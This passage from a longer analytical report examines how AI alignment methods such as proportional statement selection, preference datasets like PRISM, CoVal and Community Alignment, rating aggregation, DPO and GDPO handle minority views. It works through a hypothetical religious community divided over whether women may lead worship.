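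The dissenters' claim to 11 principles depends on a stronger version of justified representation, called proportional justified representation, which *Justified Representation* (2025) defines. If a group is at least 11 times the qualifying size and its members all approve of the same 11 or more statements, the final list must include at least 11 statements that each have the approval of at least one member. The dissenters are numerous enough, but the reformers and critics would all have to approve of the same 11 statements. If they made separate claims, the reformers would be entitled to 7 and the critics to 3.

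Even the stronger version guarantees dissenters less than it seems to, because principles that everyone likes count towards their 11. The dissenters presumably approve of the principles about honesty, kindness and privacy, so the list may already satisfy their claim even if it doesn't mention women leading worship. One remedy is to set the shared principles aside and divide only the remaining places in proportion. If 55 of the 75 principles were uncontroversial, the dissenters would have a claim to 3 of the other 20, the reformers to 2 and the critics to 1.

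Generative social choice, which a Harvard team developed in another of the OpenAI-funded projects, combines proportional selection with a language model that can write new statements, so organisers are not limited to those participants proposed. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method produces several representative statements, so a minority can have its own without everyone agreeing on it. The Harvard team used a balanced version of justified representation, in which each statement on the list represents about the same number of people. This prevents a few popular statements from satisfying the condition while the rest are chosen arbitrarily.

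There is some evidence that proportional rules work better than the alternatives. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared ways of choosing statements from American discussions about protest. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of none of the chosen statements. On the two most controversial questions, proportional rules generally left fewer people unrepresented than choosing the most popular statements or those with the most agreement across political groups. Choosing the most popular statements did no better than choosing at random. The advantage of proportional rules was clearest when only two or three statements were chosen.

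The pattern held in data from an online citizens' assembly in the UK. But almost everyone will approve of something on a list of 75 principles, so these results mainly apply to short lists.

Proportional selection can also produce principles that conflict, a problem that consensus avoids. A model cannot follow both a principle to say that only men may lead worship and another to say that women may. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model and conceded that these would need much more human input. Stating whose view each principle expresses would help. For example, a model can follow both "Explain that most members believe only men may lead" and "Explain that some members argue from scripture that women may."

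### One statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, is designed to find a single statement that a group can endorse. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements intended to express their common ground. A second model predicts how each participant would rank 16 drafts, and the system keeps the winner. It repeats this until it has four winning drafts, which the participants rank themselves. They then criticise the top-ranked statement, and the system revises it in response.

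The machine's treatment of minorities is encouraging on average. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and that these incorporated dissenting voices instead of simply appealing to majorities. According to Chooi and colleagues, the study divided participants by whether they initially agreed or disagreed with a proposition. It converted the opinions and winning statements into numbers representing their meaning, estimated how much each opinion had contributed, and found that the minority's opinions had a non-negligible weight.

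Chooi and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. Similarity in meaning also wouldn't show whether the statement had kept a reformer's scriptural argument or merely mentioned that some members disagreed.

Chooi and colleagues also object to the voting rule, which lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a machine that drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement insulting a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Chooi and colleagues propose a proportional veto instead, under which a group with 15% of the participants could block any statement that all its members rank below at least 85% of the alternatives.

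For reformers, this veto has an advantage over the score that Polis uses, because software doesn't have to find them first. But it is only a veto, and Chooi and colleagues tested it on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for invented people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a mediator's statement could also set out both what a group agrees on and what it still disputes. This would give the example community's dissenters a place in the text without requiring them to win a vote.

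### What OpenAI did with disagreement

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of whom could read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking, but did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

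The participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model separately turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical.

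OpenAI says two areas stood out among the changes it declined, and its discussion of the risks suggests these were tailored political content and erotica. It argues that participants judged each response in isolation, without considering dangers such as mass political persuasion or harm to children. These are serious reasons, but the refusals also show that the company keeps the final say even when the public largely agrees. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who described OpenAI's earlier non-binding exercises as "market research".

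Disagreement among the participants themselves had less effect. OpenAI concentrated on the preferences they shared and left their divisions to future research. It did raise the possibility of several default behaviours for people with different values, and it released the participants' rankings and reasons for others to study. But a view held by 15% of participants would presumably not have led to a proposal, however good their reasons were.

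### Keeping the minority's wording

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose recording disagreement in the constitution itself. Using a Danish national model as their example, they suggest marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Underdetermined provisions cover matters the constitution deliberately leaves open, such as conflicts between different countries' laws. A contested provision would contain a primary wording and one or more minority wordings, each with a note of who proposed it and why. The minority wordings would have the same standing as the primary one, and a later review could make one of them primary, much as courts sometimes adopt an earlier dissenting opinion.

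This format would serve the example community's reformers better than the others discussed here. The constitution could state the customary rule, the reformers' argument from scripture and the critics' rejection of scripture as a guide, and attribute each to the people who hold it. How the model should use these positions is a separate decision. The model might present all three, or give the primary wording by default and keep the others available.

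The conditions for contested status could still exclude reformers. A disagreement must persist after informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and belong to a constituency rather than scattered individuals. Whoever proposes the status must show that the disagreement meets these conditions. An organised movement such as Ordain Women could probably do so, but reformers who have never met one another might not. The majority could also argue that what a scripture permits is a question of fact with a known answer.

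Beltoft and colleagues have so far tested the process only in simulation, with 1,000 artificial citizens and a 50-seat committee split between citizens and developers. They assumed the developers were well-intentioned. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of the citizens were malicious. It was less reliable at recognising dissent. Even with no malicious citizens, the committee granted only 82% of genuine claims that a provision was contested. When malicious citizens flooded it with false claims, it granted an average of 46% of genuine claims across all levels of malice tested, mostly because it ran out of time.

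The simulation also gave every provision a hidden label, harmful or not harmful, that honest members could usually recognise. The example community has no such label for women leading worship. Its leaders might regard the reformers as the malicious citizens. A committee designed to resist malicious citizens would then work against the people whose views it was supposed to record.

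## Collecting ratings and reasons for model answers

People who would struggle to write a rule for a chatbot can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect many such judgements. To make a preference dataset, a developer gathers prompts, has one or more models write several answers to each, and asks people to choose between the answers or rate them. If several people judge the same answers, the developer may merge their judgements into one.

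A reformer's views in the example community could be left out at any step. The prompts may not cover worship, and if they do, the answers may not include her argument. The developer may not have recruited anyone like her, or may have recruited her along with two people who outvote her.

### Letting people choose the subject

PRISM was the most varied public preference dataset of its time, and researchers still compare newer ones with it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research. In a survey, participants described their backgrounds and values and wrote their own instructions for how an AI should behave. Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

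Most participants held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something people would disagree on "in your community, culture or country". Four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each further turn. At the end, participants described in their own words what had been good, bad or missing.

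Asking participants for a subject that divides their own community suits reformers unusually well. A woman from the example community could ask whether her scriptures allow women to lead worship, even if no researcher had thought of the question. She could also use the slider to show how strongly she felt. But the researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, which leaves little room for an argument from scripture.

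When people write their own prompts, few of them judge the same answers. If someone rates an answer about worship badly, a developer can't easily tell whether they object to its view or its prose. In Kirk and colleagues' study, some participants happened to ask almost the same thing. In one cluster of prompts about whether God exists, seven of the participants were religious and seven were not. Across such clusters, the study found that people's preferences still differed.

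PRISM also used a simulation to test how the choice of raters affects who is well served. Different groups of participants picked the model they rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well it suited everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole fared at least as well as when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but non-white Americans fared worse. No model was the favourite of most participants. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of ranking first when an American participant saw it beside three others. These results show that a model can suit a population well on average while a minority fares worse, but they compare demographic groups, so they can't show how reformers would fare.

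### When no answer expresses the view

As Wu and Bodhwani warned, raters can't choose a view that none of the answers expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how often this is likely to happen by comparing the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 models.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand, one from each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

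For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A secular or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on an axis was the average of these scores. On these prompts, which covered subjects such as travel and wedding toasts, people within each country differed widely, but the five countries looked much alike. The same axes do separate nations on questions about God and abortion.

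The 21 models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models were rated both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both axes. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more concerned with survival values than every model, or both.

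The figure leaves out people's choices of the models' default answers, so it does not measure the share of people the models satisfied. The main analysis excluded those choices because the default usually resembled the secular or self-expression answer, which gave that side two options. With the default included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular. Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, and Indians, who chose it least, chose it 35% of the time. Many people evidently liked the default answers, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own only 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the axis and language. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

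The models' leaning matters because developers usually create a menu of answers by drawing several independently. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer only 30%, averaged across the models. Increasing a model's randomness didn't reliably help, because answers can differ in wording but express the same values.

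To fix this, the researchers had a model write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. This is a large improvement, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer.

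Collecting answers from many models worked less well than generating deliberately different answers from one. The researchers took PRISM's opening prompts, had GPT-4o act as a rater who always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer, and trained models on those choices. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did little to improve how well the trained models expressed the chosen value. When the answers were deliberately different and came from a single model, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both supplied the choices and graded the results, so the experiment is a fair test of the answers offered but gives little evidence of how human raters would have chosen.

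Meta used the same technique to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with a separate group of paid raters from the five countries. For each conversation's opening prompt, the raters saw three deliberately different answers and Llama's default answer.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
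| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of individual comparisons |

When ten people judge the same prompt, a developer can see directly where they disagree. If the ten were a random sample of the example community, they would have a 65% chance of including at least one reformer. Written explanations could help a reformer even more. If she settled for an answer about equal rights, she could add that she would have preferred one about scripture. A developer who trained only on the choices would lose that comment.

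### Which view goes missing

Meta's results suggest that a menu of English answers often includes the critic's, because the models' default answers already lean towards personal autonomy and away from religion and authority. Liberal criticism of a traditional community may therefore be well represented. The menu is more likely to lack the answers of the traditional majority and of a reformer who argues from within the tradition.

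This is an inference, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested everyday requests, not disputes within a religion such as whether women may lead worship. They showed that traditional answers were scarce, but not which side a model would take in such a dispute or what reasons it would give.

Their measure couldn't have identified reformers anyway. The definition given to GPT-4o associated traditional values with religion, deference to authority and established customs, and it associated secular values with less religion and more acceptance of social change. A devout woman who wants her community to change combines parts of both. A menu could therefore include answers from both ends of the scale and still contain nothing she would say.

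Suppose 1,000 raters, divided in the same proportions as the example community, each choose the answer closest to their own view. Those who think only men may lead worship choose a neutral summary if no other answer is closer to their view. The table shows all the raters' choices from three invented menus of answers.

| Answer | Ordinary menu | Menu with both ends of the scale | Menu with the reformers' answer too |
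|---|---|---|---|
| Women may lead because people have equal rights | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Women may lead because scripture allows it | Not offered | Not offered | 100 |
| Only men may lead | Not offered | 700 | 700 |
| Neutral summary of the dispute | 850 | 150 | 150 |

When members choose from the ordinary menu of answers, a community in which 70% oppose women leading worship appears overwhelmingly neutral. The more varied menu corrects this, but the reformers still look like secular egalitarians. A model trained on those choices might learn that everyone in the community who wants change argues from equal rights, which is how the majority's leaders might like to portray them.

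The gap may change if the developer tells a model whom to speak for. The answer may then be more conservative than the group itself, as with Durmus and colleagues' question about Russia. A default answer may omit the community's tradition, an answer written "as a member of the community" may omit its dissenters, and both may omit its reformers. The views missing from the menu of answers might also differ for a Hindi-speaking community, because some of Meta's 21 models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

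The most direct way to find a missing answer is to ask raters what they would have preferred. Meta's researchers did this in a preliminary study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe an alternative if none of the answers met their expectations, and they wrote their preferred answers to four further prompts. The researchers used the results to decide which scales of values to study. A profile builder could go further and include the reformers' own answers among those that everyone else judges.

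### Recording the reasons

A ranking shows which answer people liked but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset that records the reasons as criteria for a good answer. The participants were the roughly 1,000 people from the company's public-input survey. After ranking four answers to a prompt, each person rated six criteria from −10 (the model should firmly avoid this) to 10 (the model should definitely do this). They could also write their own criteria.

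OpenAI reports that three of the four answers were meant to express different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and that GPT-4o supplied the fourth. Participants could react to a range of positions and then ask for something that none of the answers contained. Language models helped remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory, too subjective or irrelevant, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. This filtering could remove a reformer's criterion if a model had too little information about the tradition and classified a reference to scripture as irrelevant.

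OpenAI released the data in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, an average of about 15 per prompt, even when they conflict. For the core version, a language model rewrote each criterion as something to do rather than avoid, merged overlapping ones, and selected up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings. People reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

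One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. The full version has 13 criteria. Several require a neutral tone or evidence, and one limits the answer to the economic advantages, with no moral or religious comment. But one requires the answer to cover both possible benefits and possible harms to women, and another requires it to point out "patriarchal power dynamics" and potential drawbacks for women.

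The core version reduces those two requests to an instruction to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. A model could satisfy this by saying that wives share the housework, without mentioning any harm. The other three core criteria are a culturally sensitive tone without praise or condemnation, factual and cited advantages, and simple analogies. The core version therefore keeps a separate criterion for a suggestion about style but drops the explicit criticism of men's power over women.

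The criticism that disappeared may not have been a reformer's. The full version includes Islamic context only to explain why people practise and accept polygyny. None of its 13 criteria covers Muslim arguments against the practice, so the core version didn't drop any criticism from within Islam. The participants also weren't a sample of rural Senegal, and about a third of them lived in the United States. The example shows how criticism from an international crowd became milder, but not what Senegalese women think or how many of them object.

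### How CoVal counts a criterion

To score a model's answer with the full version, OpenAI adds up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and divides by the highest total possible. For each criterion,

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

At the same average rating, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that only its author rated, because the fourth root of 16 is 2 and the fourth root of 1 is 1. This matters because participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each criterion a participant wrote has exactly one rater.

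This rule is quite generous to a lone dissenter, considering that it compares 16 people with one. If the reformer writes "Explain that our scriptures allow women to lead" and rates it 8, it contributes 8 × 1 = 8. Suppose OpenAI had instead included this criterion among the six that everyone rated. If the 16 raters were divided like the example community, with opponents giving it −8, supporters 8 and the unsure 0, the average would be −4.4 and the contribution −4.4 × 2 = −8.8. The model would then lose points for presenting her argument, so she does better in the score when nobody else rates her idea.

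The scoring also doesn't distinguish between one person's odd preference and a view that many people share but only one thought to write down. Showing each new criterion to a few other participants would help, if the developer reported the spread of their ratings as well as the average.

The core version gives every selected criterion equal weight, so a minority's views count only if criteria expressing them are selected. A criterion rated only by its enthusiastic author would benefit from a high average rating, but it would still have to be compatible with the other criteria. If the core list already includes a criterion that only men may lead worship, then, as on Polis, a criterion about mentioning the disagreement is more likely to be selected than one saying that women may lead.

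OpenAI tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants, most of whom had taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The full version agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs and the core version on 76%. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that the core version preserves most of the information in the full one. This is true for information about the crowd's average preferences, but a criterion that matters only to a minority could be dropped without changing either percentage much.

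### Merging conflicting ratings

Many developers keep one label per answer and never publish the separate ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAAI, a large annual AI research conference, compared five ways of dealing with disagreement among raters. In the experiment, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities.

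The answers came from a model without safety training. According to the extended version of the paper, the model answered some prompts with no special instruction and others as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. An average of 3.1 people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

The researchers merged the toxicity ratings in each of the five ways and fine-tuned seven small models on the merged ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

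| Treatment of the ratings | Average reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
| Keep the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. This is good evidence that majority voting discards useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since keeping every rating leaves about three per answer instead of one. Requiring full agreement also discards many answers entirely. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

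The majority vote may also have been a weak baseline. With about three raters and five possible ratings, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random, so it is not surprising that majority voting gave a result close to keeping one person's rating.

None of this measures whether a model represents dissenters. In the example community, suppose three random members judge whether each answer permitting women to lead worship is acceptable, and only the 15% who favour women leading say yes. If a developer keeps every judgement, or one at random for each answer, 15% of the labels are yes on average. If she uses majority voting, about 6% are yes, because at least two of the three members must say yes. If she keeps only unanimous cases, she discards about 38% of the answers, and about 0.5% of the rest are labelled yes.

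Keeping one random judgement therefore preserves the dissenters' share much better than majority voting, but in the experiment it reduced toxicity slightly less. A developer who chose a method by its toxicity score could so end up with fewer dissenting views in the data. Fine-tuning might also make a model more polite about women without making it better at explaining why some believers want women to lead worship.

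Ali and colleagues also compared ratings from different groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. That gap is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and using majority voting. There was also considerable disagreement within each group. On a measure of agreement about toxicity where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, men and women each scored 0.38, liberals 0.39 and conservatives 0.33.

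## Fitting a model to the profile

Training can remove dissenting views from a model's answers even when the developer keeps every judgement and the raters include dissenters in the right proportion.

### How preference training magnifies a majority

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training that needs no separate model to predict people's choices. Suppose every member of the example community chooses between answer A, that only men may lead worship, and answer B, that women may too. The unsure members follow custom, so 85% choose A and 15% choose B.

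DPO adjusts the model's odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Let r₀ be the odds before training, r the odds afterwards, and p the share of people who choose A. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss, which averages out to

loss = −p · log σ(βm) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βm), where m = log(r / r₀)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β (beta) controls how tightly training holds the model to its starting point, and a lower β lets it move further. The odds with the lowest loss follow in three steps:

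1. The slope of the loss with respect to m is β(σ(βm) − p), which is zero when σ(βm) = p.
2. Solving this gives βm = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Dividing by β and undoing the logarithms gives r = r₀ × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Training therefore multiplies the model's starting odds by the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. The odds of the vote are 85 to 15, or about 5.67. If the model starts with even odds and β is 1, it will give the minority's answer 15% of the time. If β is 0.1, the value that Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, the final odds are 5.67 to the tenth power, or about 34 million to 1, so the model will give the minority's answer about 3 times in 100 million.

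| Share who choose the minority's answer | Its probability if β = 1 | If β = 0.5 | If β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 3% | 0.000003% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |

(All rows assume even starting odds.)

When β is low, starting with a model that favours the minority's answer makes little difference. A model that gave that answer nine times out of ten before training would give it about 26 times in 100 million afterwards. The starting point matters much more when β is 1. With starting odds of 3 to 1 in favour of custom, the minority's 15% would shrink to under 6%.

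The magnification comes from treating disagreement as noise, an assumption Sorensen and colleagues identified in such methods. If everyone judged quality on the same scale, an 85% vote would be strong evidence that A is better, and a good model should nearly always give A. The assumption is reasonable when raters are checking a summary for errors and some read carelessly, but the 15% in the example community haven't misread anything.

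The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate program, has the same problem. With the same limit on how far the model may move, both methods have the same ideal end point. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without any limit, the model always gives the answer favored by even the slightest majority. If support for one answer rose from 49.9% to 50.1%, the model would switch from never giving it to always giving it.

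The formula also assumes that people compare the same two answers, that every comparison counts equally, and that the model can set the odds for this question without changing its answers to others. Finally, it assumes that training continues until the loss can fall no further. Real training usually stops well before that, and real answers can be worded in many ways, so nobody should expect to measure 3 in 100 million. The formula is better evidence of which way training pushes a model than of how often the finished model will express a minority's view.

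Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, used DPO to train two small models on conflicting opinions and tracked how strongly each model preferred the answers people had chosen over the ones they had rejected. The preference grew when the chosen answer expressed the most common opinion, but when it expressed the rarest, the models preferred the rejected answer, and did so more strongly as training went on.

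### Training on survey answers

Ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the answers in the training data, should represent minorities better. For the same two answers, its loss is −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q), where q is the model's probability of giving A. This loss is lowest when q equals p, so a model that learned the example community's answers perfectly would give the dissenting answer 15% of the time.

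Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers, once with all 14 countries in their data and once without the United States and Australia. The models then answered 31 questions as particular people, described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Their answers moved between 1.7 and 11.9 points closer to those of the real people on a 100-point scale, but became much more uniform.

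| | People | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries (0 to 100) | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 50.0% | 38.5% to 41.6% | 45.8% to 57.7% |
| Different options used, on average | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |

The diversity score compares the answers a model gives when responding as people from different countries, so it shows whether the model distinguishes Jordanians from Americans, but not whether the Jordanians it simulates disagree with one another. The other two measures are better evidence of disagreement within a group. Compared with people, nine of the 12 fine-tuned versions gave the most common answer more often, and all 12 used fewer than half as many options. Zhang and colleagues calculated both measures across the whole evaluation set, but a model that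 gives nearly everyone the same answer can't show much disagreement within any one country.

Some of this uniformity may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They set the models' randomness to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. A model that had learned the example community's 85%/15% split exactly would therefore choose A every time. Demographic details are also weak predictors of who dissents, so the most likely answer would be the same for almost every person described. The models gave more varied answers before fine-tuning, also with randomness set to zero, but some of that variety may have been error.

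Accurate learning can't explain all the results, though. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of survey respondents said "trust somewhat" and 26.9% said "do not trust very much", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave the second answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to a cautious option close to most of the others. A community could therefore end up with a model that represents neither its majority nor its reformers.

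Fine-tuning also didn't improve accuracy for everyone. For the Nigerian subgroup that the models matched worst, fine-tuning on all 14 countries lowered the match in three of the six models, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left out the United States and Australia, the match fell in all six. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether preference training would have done more damage or less.

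### Training on the most common answer

A developer can also remove minority answers before training begins, as the Singapore researchers did when they kept only each subgroup's most common answer. Zhao and colleagues did the same with Pew's American surveys for 13 groups, each defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They mainly wanted to test whether training a model on a group's opinions also changes how readily it agrees with users.

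A language model rewrote each survey question as something a person might ask a chatbot, and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, a reply arguing for the group's most common answer became the "chosen" one, and a reply arguing for any other answer became the "rejected" one. The researchers deleted replies that hedged or presented both sides, and dropped questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer.

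In the example community, every training pair would teach the model to prefer "no". The reformers' argument would appear only as something to avoid, and the filter would delete any reply that said members disagree. A group that split 51 to 49 would produce the same kind of pairs as a unanimous one. In the formula above, p is always 1, so the loss keeps falling as the minority's answer becomes rarer, and the decline stops only when training ends.

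Zhao and colleagues tested four small models on 265 questions held out of training. On average across models and groups, the models preferred the group's most common answer on 39.8% of questions at baseline, 47.1% with DPO and 44.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Just stating the group in a prompt raised the share to 40.9%. The share rose from 40.5% to 53.4% for models trained for Democrats and from 34.9% to 41.7% for those trained for Republicans, which roughly doubled the gap between the two.

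These are real improvements at predicting what is typical of a group, but they are not evidence about its dissenters. Zhao and colleagues write, "We claim nothing about reproducing within-group spread." They defend this choice by arguing that a chat assistant takes one stance per conversation. They also concede that their method rejects every answer except the most common one, including those a large minority chose.

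### Steering with a prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still instruct it to answer as a member of a particular group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people. The comparison covered 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision, and used open questions on subjects such as immigration. Wang et al. concluded that the models flattened these groups, leaving out differences among people who share an identity.

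Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn from text, which rewards them for producing likely words. This is at most part of the explanation, because the training loss is lowest when a model reproduces the whole range of what people write. Later preference training may well narrow the range further.

Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes portrayed a group as outsiders would. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. They point out that writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. Models could easily portray religious reformers this way too. A reformer writing for fellow believers can say "our scriptures" without naming her church, so a model may associate the church's name mainly with what journalists and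 critics say about it.

More detailed descriptions don't necessarily help. In *More Is Not More*, Qiyang Yao (2026) tested seven newer chat models on 100 questions from real users. Giving the model a one-sentence occupation, such as elementary school teacher, produced most of the increase in the variety of opinions. Adding age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase it further, and reduced it in some models. A moderate increase in randomness had almost no effect in this experiment, although Wang and colleagues had recommended more randomness as a partial remedy. Variety is necessary but not sufficient, since a model could express many opinions that nobody in the community holds.

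Prompts can even produce too much disagreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers sorted people's survey answers into five clusters per topic and turned each cluster into a description of someone's values. Two models used these descriptions to simulate citizens' assemblies. Initial variety of opinion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7 on the study's scale, higher than in the human assemblies. So prompts based on people's views instead of their demographic traits don't necessarily flatten opinion. During the discussions, however, the simulated members came to agree more on the considerations behind a decision than on the decision itself, the reverse of what happened among people. That would be a problem for the example community's reformers, since only their reasons distinguish them from its critics.

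*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, the July 2026 study of thirteen country conditions, compared four kinds of prompt. One only used the country's language, one said the user was from the country, one told the model to answer as if it were from there, and one asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how far each prompt moved the models' answers towards the survey results, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. Negative numbers mean the answers moved away from the survey results.

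| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict someone's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and the gains were largest on religion. The models evidently encode a good deal of information about which countries are devout. But the paper's 21,008 answers include only one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question, so they can't show whether a model also encodes how much people in a country disagree.

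Scoring one answer against a distribution also rewards the majority's view. If the example community's options are "no", "unsure" and "yes", in that order, the distance from the distribution is 0.225 for "no", 0.425 for "unsure" and 0.775 for "yes". A single answer can't reach zero, and "no" comes closest. A prompt that improves the score on such a question therefore moves the model towards the majority. This matters most when a user mentions only where she lives, because a reformer may then get an answer that suits her neighbours better than it suits her.

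### Separating the views before training on them

Yao and colleagues designed Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) to keep the choices of people with opposing views from cancelling out. The model first picks a "belief", a labelled position such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a reply that expresses it.

The training loss has a part for each stage. One part penalises any difference between the probability the model gives each belief and the share of the group that holds it. The other part is DPO, except that each comparison comes with the belief of the person who made it. In the example community, the model would learn to prefer answer B when the belief is "yes" and answer A when it is "no", so the majority's choices would no longer count against the dissenters' answer.

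To test this, Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn questions from GlobalOpinionQA into short conversations. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between each country's distribution of opinions and that of the trained Pythia-2.8B, the larger of their two base models. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Country | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
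|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

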